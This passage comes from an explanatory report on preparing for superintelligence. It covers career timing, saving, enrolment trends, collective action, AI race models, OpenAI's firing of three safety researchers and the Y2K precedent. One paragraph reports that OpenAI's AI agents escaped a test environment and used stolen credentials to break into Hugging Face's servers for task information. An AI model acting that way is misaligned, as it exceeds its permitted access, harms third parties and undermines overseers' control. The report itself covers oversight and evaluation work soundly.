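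- **Median date.** If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, skipping the degree gives seven years of work. Taking it gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is also seven. The options tie.
- **Full distribution of dates.** The degree wins narrowly, because it pays off well if AI arrives late.
- **Decision importance.** Someone who skips the degree works through periods weighted 15, 25 and 20, a total of 60. The degree gives up the first period and adds 40% to the other two, for a total of 63.
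- **Importance and leverage.** The three periods now have weights of 44, 24 and 19. The totals become 87 without the degree and 60 with it, so the degree clearly loses.

The last step depends mostly on the leverage multiplier. With Greenblatt's weights, the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work in the eight years after. At tlevin's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double a person's effectiveness to break even. But the multiplier may be wrong for some kinds of work. Forethought expects work on preventing AI-assisted coups to have the most leverage if AI arrives late, so the degree could easily be the better choice for someone who plans to do that work.

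tlevin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's. The degree is at least flexible, since it remains useful if nothing dramatic happens before 2029, whereas research aimed at a late arrival has to guess what AI will look like by then. But tlevin is on a four-year leave from a master's programme and will probably not go back.

### 80,000 Hours and its three timelines

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, made AGI its main focus in April 2025. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it encouraged readers to ask whether their work should produce results sooner, whatever cause they worked on. It also said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

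Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, gave more detailed advice in May 2026, in a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours about his new book. He plans with three timelines:

- The people at the leading AI companies are right. They build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030.
- The same thing happens more slowly, because computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
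- Current methods stop working or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd says he thinks most people should not act as if the shortest timeline were true. Some people argue that everyone should, because the world would be least prepared in that case and extra help would matter most. Todd disagrees because experience can make people much more useful. If AGI arrives in 2029, a student who has just started college might not graduate in time, but someone who has spent ten years working up through government may be 10 or 100 times more able to help than a new graduate. He therefore suggests aiming at a date somewhat later than the shortest timeline. Established people have less career capital left to gain, so they can concentrate on the next few years.

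Todd says the best year to aim for is where a person's rising ability crosses the falling leverage of the work. More exactly, it is the year in which their product is highest:

effect in year *t* = ability in year *t* × leverage in year *t*

Continuing to build career capital is worthwhile as long as ability grows fast enough to offset the loss of leverage. tlevin's multipliers imply that leverage will fall by about 20% a year until the early 2030s, so ability would have to grow by 25% a year to compensate. Todd mentions in passing two figures for growth in usefulness over ten years, which would lead to opposite advice for a student. Becoming 10 times as useful means growing by 26% a year, which barely offsets the loss, so the chance of being too late would favour acting sooner. Becoming 100 times as useful means growing by 58% a year, which would justify a long apprenticeship.

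For people who want to help soon, Todd recommends a few weeks or months of preparation. He advises them to take a short course, talk to people at organisations they might join, and ask what they could do over the next three months to become strong candidates. Then they should apply widely, including for fellowships, and produce real work to show employers. He says many organisations need managers, accountants, lawyers and people who can write, as well as technical researchers. Many of these jobs attract a lot of applicants, so he suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

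Careers also change in ways people didn't plan. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to stay in the subject, but couldn't see how to have much impact there. After exploring other paths, she worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, then moved into AI ethics, and eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

### Being in place when a crisis begins

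Todd's reasoning assumes that influence builds up fairly smoothly, but in policy it often comes in bursts. Pandemic specialists could spend years trying to interest governments in their plans, and then in March 2020 governments suddenly wanted those plans. Some of the most influential people that month had written them, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly.

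Some people who work on AI policy plan their careers around a few unpredictable chances to influence policy in the next one to four years, which they expect to account for most of what they will ever achieve. They therefore advise others to prepare broadly, stay close to the officials who will make the decisions, and stay flexible enough to drop everything when a crisis starts. They are sceptical of six-year doctorates and want people to review their plans every few months. They think newcomers can still contribute, because many questions in AI policy are so new that a motivated person can become a leading expert on one within a year.

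This argument is stronger against long training than against short training. Suppose a single crisis decides everything, it is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, and training doubles a person's usefulness when it comes. Someone who takes a two-year course has a one-in-five chance of missing the crisis, so their expected usefulness is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 1 for someone who is in place from the start. Someone who takes a six-year doctorate has a three-in-five chance of missing it, so their expected usefulness is only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the crisis is instead certain to come within four years, with each year equally likely, the two-year course gives the same expected usefulness as no training, and the doctorate gives none.

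The evidence for planning this way is mostly anecdotal. People remember the outsiders who made a difference in March 2020, but nobody has counted those who kept themselves free for a crisis that never came or that a different ministry handled. Reaching a useful position can also take years. A politician may start in a state legislature before reaching national office, which is why Forethought considers support for junior candidates more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or later.

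### Saving, borrowing and raising children

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, takes rapid AI progress seriously in his job because AI could make it easier to design dangerous viruses. He has mostly ignored it in his personal planning. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), he describes saving for retirement, buying solar panels based on past electricity prices, booking dance performances a year or more ahead, and raising his children for what is essentially "the world of the recent past".

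He defends this by arguing that private choices matter most if AI proves less disruptive. If AI becomes extremely capable, things will probably go either very well or very badly, and saving carefully will have done little for someone who ends up rich or dead. But if AI changes the world only about as much as the internet did, savings and schooling will matter as much as they always have. So households can reasonably plan for that world even if they don't think it's the most likely outcome.

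This argument is weaker for saving than for most other choices, because money spent today brings some enjoyment in every future, while savings help only in some. Suppose a person is dividing a sum between now and retirement, and each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction in either period. Ignoring interest, the best share to save is

share saved = *p*/(1 + *p*)

where *p* is the chance that the savings will be of any use. If they certainly will be, the person should save half. If the chance is 50%, the best share falls to a third. An expectation of superintelligence is thus a reason to save somewhat less, but a poor reason to stop.

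In an intermediate case, AI takes over most paid work and the gains go mainly to people who already own assets. Todd told 80,000 Hours that AI will most likely increase inequality, because labour will matter less relative to capital. Savings would then matter more, since people could not rebuild them from wages. Todd isn't very worried about this for himself, because he expects that society may be 100 or 1,000 times richer if humanity gets through the transition. He thinks ordinary people would end up worse off only if inequality rose enormously and governments redistributed almost nothing, but a family that saves nothing is relying on him being right.

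Kaufman makes some exceptions. He is wary of locking money up and thinks the solar panels may have been a mistake, because cash would have kept more options open. He is a bit more willing to put off medical treatment that is unpleasant now and has slow benefits, in case medicine improves quickly. He suspects that the stock market underestimates AI, but he hasn't acted on this because picking the winners is hard. According to Forethought, shares in today's leading AI companies are a bet on superintelligence arriving early, since over a longer period other companies may overtake them or a slump may wipe out much of their value.

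Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recommends living a fairly normal life. Saving for retirement, pursuing a career and having children are worthwhile in many possible futures, whereas taking on large debts turns out well only if a particular prediction comes true. Kaufman is less sure about children and thinks AI could be a reason to have them earlier or to wait. Parents who mostly look forward to their children's first few years have less to lose if superintelligence arrives early than those who look forward to grandchildren.

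Some people have already made large financial commitments. One reader who replied to *Donating 80% while it still counts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had brought forward so many donations that they had very little left in liquid assets. Another felt slightly anxious about their small retirement savings. Giving early may well be right if the money can do more good now, but a donor can't take it back if superintelligence turns out to be thirty years away.

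### What students are already doing

Students have to predict the job market several years ahead, and in the United States fewer are now choosing computer science. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reported in October that enrolment in computer and information science had fallen by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. Enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 4.3% at two-year colleges.

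Computer science enrolment fell in 2025 after a long boom. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), the number of students in four-year programmes rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then dropped to 206,442 in 2025. Two years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, enrolment was still above its 2018 level. One student who enrolled at a specialist college in 2023 graduated this year with $96,000 of debt and works as a cashier while looking for a web developer job.

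These figures can't show whether students were acting on a forecast about AI, because the Clearinghouse counts enrolments and doesn't ask for reasons. *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall*, a report on the previous year's figures, points to layoffs at technology companies as well as fears about AI, in a subject that has gone through booms and busts before. Graduate students also face new limits on federal loans, as The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) notes. A student can also expect a bad market for junior programmers in 2030 without having any opinion about superintelligence.

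The figures also don't show that students are turning away from computing altogether. Nearly 80,000 students were studying data science or data analytics by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*, and both subjects were growing. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes computer science departments that are busier than ever because students of psychology or music want to learn about AI. Northwestern University has fewer new computer science majors but is trying to hire three more professors. The 2026 figures are preliminary, and the Clearinghouse will publish final ones in January.

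It is unclear whether these students are choosing well. Brian Rosenberg, a former college president, told MarketWatch that what students think will lead to jobs when they enter college often no longer does when they leave. The head of the college where the cashier studied expects falling enrolment to eventually create a shortage of graduates, though he has an interest in saying so.

Todd warns against leaving an occupation too early. When cash machines spread, each bank branch needed about half as many tellers. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of tellers rose for another 20 years before online banking reduced it. Software jobs could follow a similar path, but much faster. Todd advises students to look for skills that AI will find hard to learn, that become more useful alongside AI, that society could use much more of, and that other workers can't pick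 up quickly. He also wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber instead, because the gap in pay is still large and may take a long time to close. But he thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone already undecided between a trade and college.

### Objections to planning a career this way

One complaint is that most of this advice is for a small elite. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), written by someone trying to plan a career, found the available practical advice shallow ("learn to prompt"), quickly out of date, or "aimed at a tiny elite" who could get a job at a leading AI company. The complaint is largely fair. Even the career example at the start of this section assumes someone who can afford two years without pay. Todd's list of useful occupations is much broader than AI research, and he points out that people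 can donate, write or campaign without changing jobs. But a formula about leverage is little help to someone who drives a delivery van to support a family, and for most people the preparations that matter will be those made by governments and employers.

People who take the advice risk burning out. If they expect only a few years of useful work, they may give up things they would otherwise keep. One person in the field described spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco while their spouse and child lived in Boston, which they would not have done with the thirty-year timeline they held in 2019. Overwork can also reduce the total value of a person's work. In the career example, suppose someone works 50% harder than in option A, achieves 1.5 units a year, and burns out permanently after three years. Their work is worth 3.0 units, compared with 3.4 for working steadily, even though there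 is an 80% chance that superintelligence will have arrived by the time they burn out. Overworking is better only if late work counts for much less, and then by only 3.0 units to 2.9.

Talk of dates may add to the strain. In the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, one participant argued that timelines create panic and lead people to quibble with the forecasts instead of facing the evidence behind them. Todd, however, feels less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best at it.

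The last objection is that new models appear every few weeks, and people who rewrite their plans each time will never finish anything. Someone who needs six months to become useful in a new job and changes jobs every year spends half their career getting started. Those who plan around crises accept some of this lost time because they want to be able to move quickly. Ord instead suggests that people who take a late arrival seriously should spend less time on daily AI news. Todd treats changing path as a skill that becomes more valuable as the world changes faster. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, he also recommends an "ABZ" plan: a preferred path, some nearby alternatives, and a fallback if everything goes wrong. A person who has to change course then already has alternatives worked out.

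It also helps to work out in advance how much a forecast would have to change to justify changing the plan. In the career example, if the probabilities of the two earlier dates stay in the same proportion and there is no loss of leverage, training first is the better option as long as the chance of arrival in year 10 is above one in seven. A new model that lowers that chance from 20% to 15% may be alarming, but staying in the course is still the better option.

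## What individuals can do alone and what needs institutions

Some preparations for superintelligence will not come from individual choices, however well people plan their careers. Many are public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who didn't pay for them. A reliable alignment method would protect people who had never heard of it, and so would a system that spots dangerous new AI abilities early. Economists expect people to supply too little of such goods.

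### Why self-interest supplies too little

Suppose 100 people can each pay 1 unit towards preparing for superintelligence, and each payment gives everyone in the group a benefit worth 0.05 units. Each payment then produces 5 units of benefit in total, but the person who made it receives only 0.05.

| One person's choice | Result if the other 99 pay | Result if nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4.00 | −0.95 |
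| Don't pay | 4.95 | 0 |

A self-interested person is 0.95 units better off not paying, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays, and each person ends up 4 units worse off than if all had paid. Explaining the danger to them more clearly wouldn't help, because they already understand it.

A binding rule would get all 100 people to contribute. Each has reason to vote for a compulsory payment of 1, and would still come out ahead if running the scheme cost each person another 3. To deter evasion, the expected penalty has to exceed the 0.95 that an evader saves. If inspectors catch half of all evaders, a fine of 2 is enough, but if they catch one in ten, the fine has to be more than 9.5.

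In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to act in their common interest unless they can compel members to contribute or offer something that only contributors receive, such as the insurance some trade unions provide. Small groups do better, partly because one member may gain enough to pay for everybody without being compelled. Large countries are sometimes in this position. An AI catastrophe would do the United States so much harm that it might sensibly fund safety research even if no other country contributed.

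Other groups solve the problem without much help from a state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many of them in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s their cooperative worked out a rota. Each September the fishers list the usable spots and draw lots for them. Every day each boat moves one spot to the east, and after January they all move west, so everyone gets a turn in the best waters. A fisher who finds another boat in that day's spot knows who has cheated.

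Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that members could help change, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that started small. Governments often helped in the background. For example, Alanya's fishers gave copies of their list to the mayor and the local police.

When people deal with each other repeatedly, cooperation is much easier to sustain if they quickly notice when someone stops paying. Suppose each of the 100 people keeps paying only as long as everyone else does. Someone who stops gains 0.95 in that round and then loses 4 in every later one, so paying is the better choice if the chance of each further round is above about 19%. If the others take ten rounds to notice, that chance has to be above about 85%.

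### Where the free-rider argument stops

All of this assumes that people care only about themselves. Suppose a person counts a unit of benefit to a stranger as worth some fraction *w* of a unit to themselves. Paying is then worthwhile if

0.05 + 4.95*w* > 1

which is true for any *w* above about 0.19. Somebody who cares about strangers a fifth as much as about themselves will pay even if nobody else does. The size of the group hardly matters to such a person. If each payment spread the same 5 units over a million people, the payer's own return would almost vanish, but the necessary *w* would only rise to 0.20.

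Todd and tlevin's career advice is for people who already want to help, so free riding is no objection to it. Free riding does suggest that there will be too few such people, and that most of them will give up only a modest part of their time and income.

Altruists may still duplicate each other's work. Suppose ten researchers each pick one of ten equally important problems at random, and one researcher is enough for each problem. On average, they will leave about 3.5 problems untouched. If they all pick the top problem on the same published ranking, they will leave nine. They could avoid most of this by telling each other their plans, or by applying to a funder who can see what others are doing. This takes some kind of institution, but a mailing list might be enough.

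Some gaps would remain even if everybody's plans were public. No volunteer can order a company to hand over its test results, and few can promise to keep a monitoring programme running for thirty years.

The hardest problem for altruists is that they cannot make others show the same restraint. An engineer or a whole company can refuse to build a system that seems too dangerous, but the danger remains if a rival builds it anyway. Only an authority that covers all of them can prevent that, unless the rivals have their own reasons to hold back.

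### Companies that are reluctant to slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Pachocki, Clark and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who sought government help despite having more influence over AI than almost any other individual.

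A company that slows down bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the added safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives further reasons why companies may do too little. Many harms from AI fall on outsiders, and some are too diffuse or delayed to trace to a particular developer. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over the long term. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes such failures of cooperation from race dynamics, in which competition directly undermines safety. A race is harder to escape than ordinary free riding because a company that holds back also improves its rivals' chances of winning the market.

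*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could reduce the risk from racing. It models three companies going through the same stretch of development as in Gan's study of how one company divides its computing power. When they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. Each company races partly because it considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and partly because finishing first improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan removes these two causes in both possible orders and averages the results, which attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the prize. That share falls to 44% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%.

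If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if the same rule applied to every company. Extra safety research is also a poor substitute for a slower pace. In Gan's model, even if every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as a way out of the race, and this would at least reduce duplication.

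These figures are illustrative. Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that speed. The model therefore shows only how little one company's restraint would achieve if companies race because of the prize, not whether they do.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about what companies could do without a government. They model two profit-seeking firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets too far ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The outcome depends on the size of the risk:

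- If the risk is low, both firms race.
- If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- If it is high, racing is no longer stable but restraint is.

In the middle case, firms may need only a reason to expect restraint from each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement. He wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and he hoped they would start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. But the firms in this model consider only their own lost profits. The public stands to lose more than that, so it would want restraint at levels of risk where the firms would still race.

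Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Alanya's fishers could see a misplaced boat, but AI companies often can't see each other's unreleased models. The fishers also expected to keep fishing for years. A company that thinks superintelligence is a year away, and that the winner will dominate the market afterwards, has much less to fear from retaliation by its rivals. Voluntary restraint may therefore be weakest just before superintelligence arrives.

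One remedy is for companies to reveal more, but disclosure has its own collective action problem. In a RAND study, Sarma and colleagues call how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump in capabilities. The companies are best placed to measure this, but each may be reluctant to develop or share a measure alone, because competitors could learn from it and regulators or the public might react badly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the industry agree on common measurements, or that a government arrange for companies to share them. Otherwise outsiders will have to guess from indirect signs, which are far less reliable.

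Some companies already publish figures of this kind. Anthropic has disclosed how much of its research is done by AI with only high-level supervision, and OpenAI has published its models' pretraining losses. But each company chooses what to measure and when to publish, so outsiders can't easily compare the figures. Olson's theory suggests that a government could encourage disclosure without fines by collecting companies' figures in the same format and showing the combined results only to companies that contribute.

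### What people inside institutions can change

Somebody has to think of a rule before an authority can impose it, and work that starts small can grow, as Dafoe's field of AI governance did. Similarly, while working at OpenAI, Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" for deliberate control of the speed of AI development, and 394 of her colleagues later signed the July statement that popularized the term. By September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several leading American AI companies had voiced support for the idea.

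In 2023 Mikita Balesni became a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI for hidden goals and deception. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from within the company. By then neither Balesni nor Wang worked at OpenAI; the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on 1 October that it had dismissed them and a third safety researcher, Tomek Korbak.

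In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

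OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company added that its work requires a high degree of trust. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that it also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

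The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, adds that the company was still writing its policies for such investigations during this one, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, so that people can check what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. According to the letter, Balesni had support from senior managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

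OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it to the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

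Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But on either account, the influence of safety staff depends heavily on their employer. The three had seen problems before almost anyone outside the company could, and had helped to investigate them. That work ended when a security guard took Korbak's badge. If OpenAI is right, employees and outside investigators need clear written rules about what they may share; if the researchers are right, employees need protection from dismissal for doing safety work. In either case, somebody independent of the company should be able to hear the dispute.

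Employees have more power when they act together, because a company can dismiss a few researchers much more easily than it can replace most of its staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Their campaign did not aim to make AI safer, and some people thought it weakened a board that was meant to put safety first.

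In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to stop making models harder to monitor, to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would be the first evaluators. The letter may have had little to do with this, since Altman had promised such access on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge and before the dismissals.

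The pilot is also much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had spoken of, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. Because the programme is voluntary, OpenAI could also end it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company has now broken up three of its safety teams, one after another.

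### Can a focus on individuals get in the way?

In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, published online in 2022, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that attention to individual behaviour can displace larger reforms. The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of how individuals behave, and the "s-frame" treats it as a matter of the rules and incentives around them. Both had long favoured low-cost measures that steer individual choices, such as reminders and better default options. They came to think this was a mistake, because the measures had achieved disappointingly little and had drawn attention and support away from taxes and regulation.

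They also argued that companies have encouraged the i-frame to avoid regulation. In the 2000s, for example, the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint" and offered people a way to calculate their own. An AI company could similarly pay for courses on staying employable while lobbying against rules for itself.

Loewenstein had tested the idea experimentally with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). People became less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a measure that signed households up to green electricity by default. This effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. People seem to have hoped for a painless solution and overestimated what the default could do.

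Many of the replies published with Chater and Loewenstein's article objected that individual and systemic measures can support each other. New rules need public support, and they work only if people understand and follow them. People who change their own behaviour may also become more willing to vote for a law that makes others do the same. The evidence that small measures reduce support for large ones comes mostly from surveys, where respondents aren't giving up a real policy.

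The criticism fits advice that tells households to save more and learn to write better prompts, which treats superintelligence as a personal problem. It applies less to career advice that sends people into government or organisations that test AI, because their work there can strengthen the s-frame. Hagmann and colleagues' result suggests that advice to individuals should say plainly how little personal preparation can do about the largest risks.

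### The dangers of acting collectively

Institutions can also make things worse. One danger is capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The largest AI companies have the most expertise and can best afford lawyers, so they may help write requirements that only they can meet. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of pacing fear it would mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected to the July statement on the day it appeared and called centralised regulation the more dangerous path, though the chief scientist of Meta's AI division had signed the statement. Others suspected that leading firms were trying to change the rules because they had fallen behind, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

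A rule can be good even if somebody profits from it. Still, regulatory capture is a good reason to prefer measures that are hard to turn against small competitors, such as duties that apply only above a certain amount of computing power. It is also a reason to have the checking done by people whom the companies neither pay nor later employ.

Governments can also abuse powers they acquire for an emergency. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and kept it in force until 2012, which allowed the police to detain people for long periods without charge. A government with the power to close data centres or take control of an AI company could use that power against its opponents. Officials and soldiers can normally help limit such abuse by refusing to carry out orders. If AI can do their jobs, that protection becomes weaker, so emergency powers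 over AI need stricter limits than usual. They should expire unless a legislature renews them, and courts should be able to review how a government uses them.

The last danger is that a central authority may impose one mistaken plan on everybody. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't gather all the local knowledge that good decisions depend on. Planners can also silence the people who would have corrected them. In 1948 the Soviet Union made the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko official doctrine and suppressed research in genetics, and Soviet biology did not begin to recover until the mid-1960s.

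AI safety research benefits from having many groups try different approaches, because nobody yet knows which approach will work. Suppose a central body can choose one approach with a 60% chance of success, or ten independent groups can each try a different approach with a 30% chance. The probability that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In practice the groups would not be fully independent, since they would share ideas and perhaps errors, but variety would still be valuable. A government can fund this research without choosing a single approach.

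### Dividing the work

Variety is much less helpful when one failure is enough to cause harm. Suppose ten companies must each judge whether a new kind of AI is safe to release. It isn't, and each company has a 5% chance of deciding that it is. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will release it is about 40%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur even if all the companies mean well.

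The way contributions to a public good combine is a useful guide to which preparations individuals can make and which need an institution. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described several possibilities in 1983. With some goods, the contributions simply add up. With a "best-shot" good, only the greatest effort counts. With a "weakest-link" good, the smallest contribution determines the result. His example was a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall, and the sea comes in at the lowest section, however high the others are.

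| How efforts combine | Example in preparing for superintelligence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The best effort counts | Finding a better way to align AI, or founding a new field | Individuals and small groups, with several funders |
| Efforts add up | Training inspectors, or strengthening hospitals' computer systems | Governments and large employers, mostly with tax money |
| The weakest effort counts | Stopping the theft or reckless release of dangerous models | An authority whose rules bind every developer |

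Individuals should take the lead where one good idea can help everyone and they don't need permission. They can start immediately, and a wrong guess wastes little more than their own time. Donors can help by backing approaches that the largest funders have rejected. Saving and retraining are also mostly up to individuals because they mainly benefit the person who does them, although people on low wages may need public money to do either.

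Governments should concentrate on what only they can do, which is mainly to tax everyone, demand information and hold every developer to the same minimum rules. They don't need to run the research themselves. Where restraint has to cover rival countries, no single government has enough authority, so the countries have to rely on agreements that each can check.

In much of the most useful work, individuals develop something that an institution can later require. For example, METR could design its tests of AI agents without anyone's permission, but it can examine OpenAI's unreleased models only while OpenAI agrees, unless a law gives METR or a public inspector the right to do so.

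## What preparing for other large risks has shown

Societies have prepared for large dangers before, and the results are a useful check on arguments based mostly on models and invented examples. Four features of a danger explain much of how well preparation works. A known date gives everyone the same deadline. If people cause the event, they may be able to prevent or postpone it. If individuals can protect themselves, less depends on governments. If practice gives planners feedback, they can find their mistakes before the real event.

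| Danger | Is the date known? | Do people cause it? | Can individuals protect themselves? | Does practice give feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 computer fault | Yes, years ahead | Yes | Owners could repair their own systems | Yes, by setting clocks forward |
| Asteroid impact | Only after detection, then very precisely | No | Hardly | Some, from tracking and one deflection test |
| Pandemic | No, but another is almost certain | Partly | Partly | Yes, from smaller outbreaks |
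| Earthquake or eruption | No for earthquakes; often days or weeks for eruptions | No | Partly, with a strong house or by leaving | Yes, from frequent smaller events |
| Climate change | No single date | Yes | Against some effects, not the cause | Yes, but slowly |
| Superintelligence | No | Yes | Hardly | Only from weaker AI |

Like earthquakes, superintelligence has an unknown date, and like climate change, it has a human cause. The biggest difficulty in preparing for it is that nobody has ever examined one, whereas engineers have examined thousands of buildings that collapsed in earthquakes.

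### The year 2000 fault: a known date

In the early decades of computing, programmers saved scarce memory by storing each year as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury noted that "the timing of Y2K is known precisely", unlike that of most economic disturbances, so firms had time to plan around it.

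The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, or $365 for each resident, according to Brown and Campbell's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), a study for the US Commerce Department. Spending peaked in 1998 and 1999 at about $30 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of GDP. Worldwide figures are much less certain. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, put the total at $200 billion, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, includes estimates of up to $500 billion.

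The private sector did most of the work, but governments coordinated it. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council under Koskinen, which set up more than 20 working groups, each linking a federal agency with one industry's trade associations. Congress made it safer for companies to share what they had found by limiting their legal liability for good-faith disclosures. Other countries started later. About 120 sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen thought that half of them probably weren't sure why they were there. Six months later, more than 170 sent delegates to the second meeting, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded, helped the latecomers learn from the rest.

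The date passed without major disruption, though some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite worked badly for a while. The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted, though he accepts that repairs prevented some minor problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither it nor Italy had serious trouble.

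Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in time. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of the failures to happen during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in the following year. Since no critical system had failed by the middle of 1999, he thinks most organisations should have switched to "fix on failure", which means repairing programs only after they break. Experts did lower their estimates of the danger: in late 1998 they expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but a year later, after tests, they expected 0.001%.

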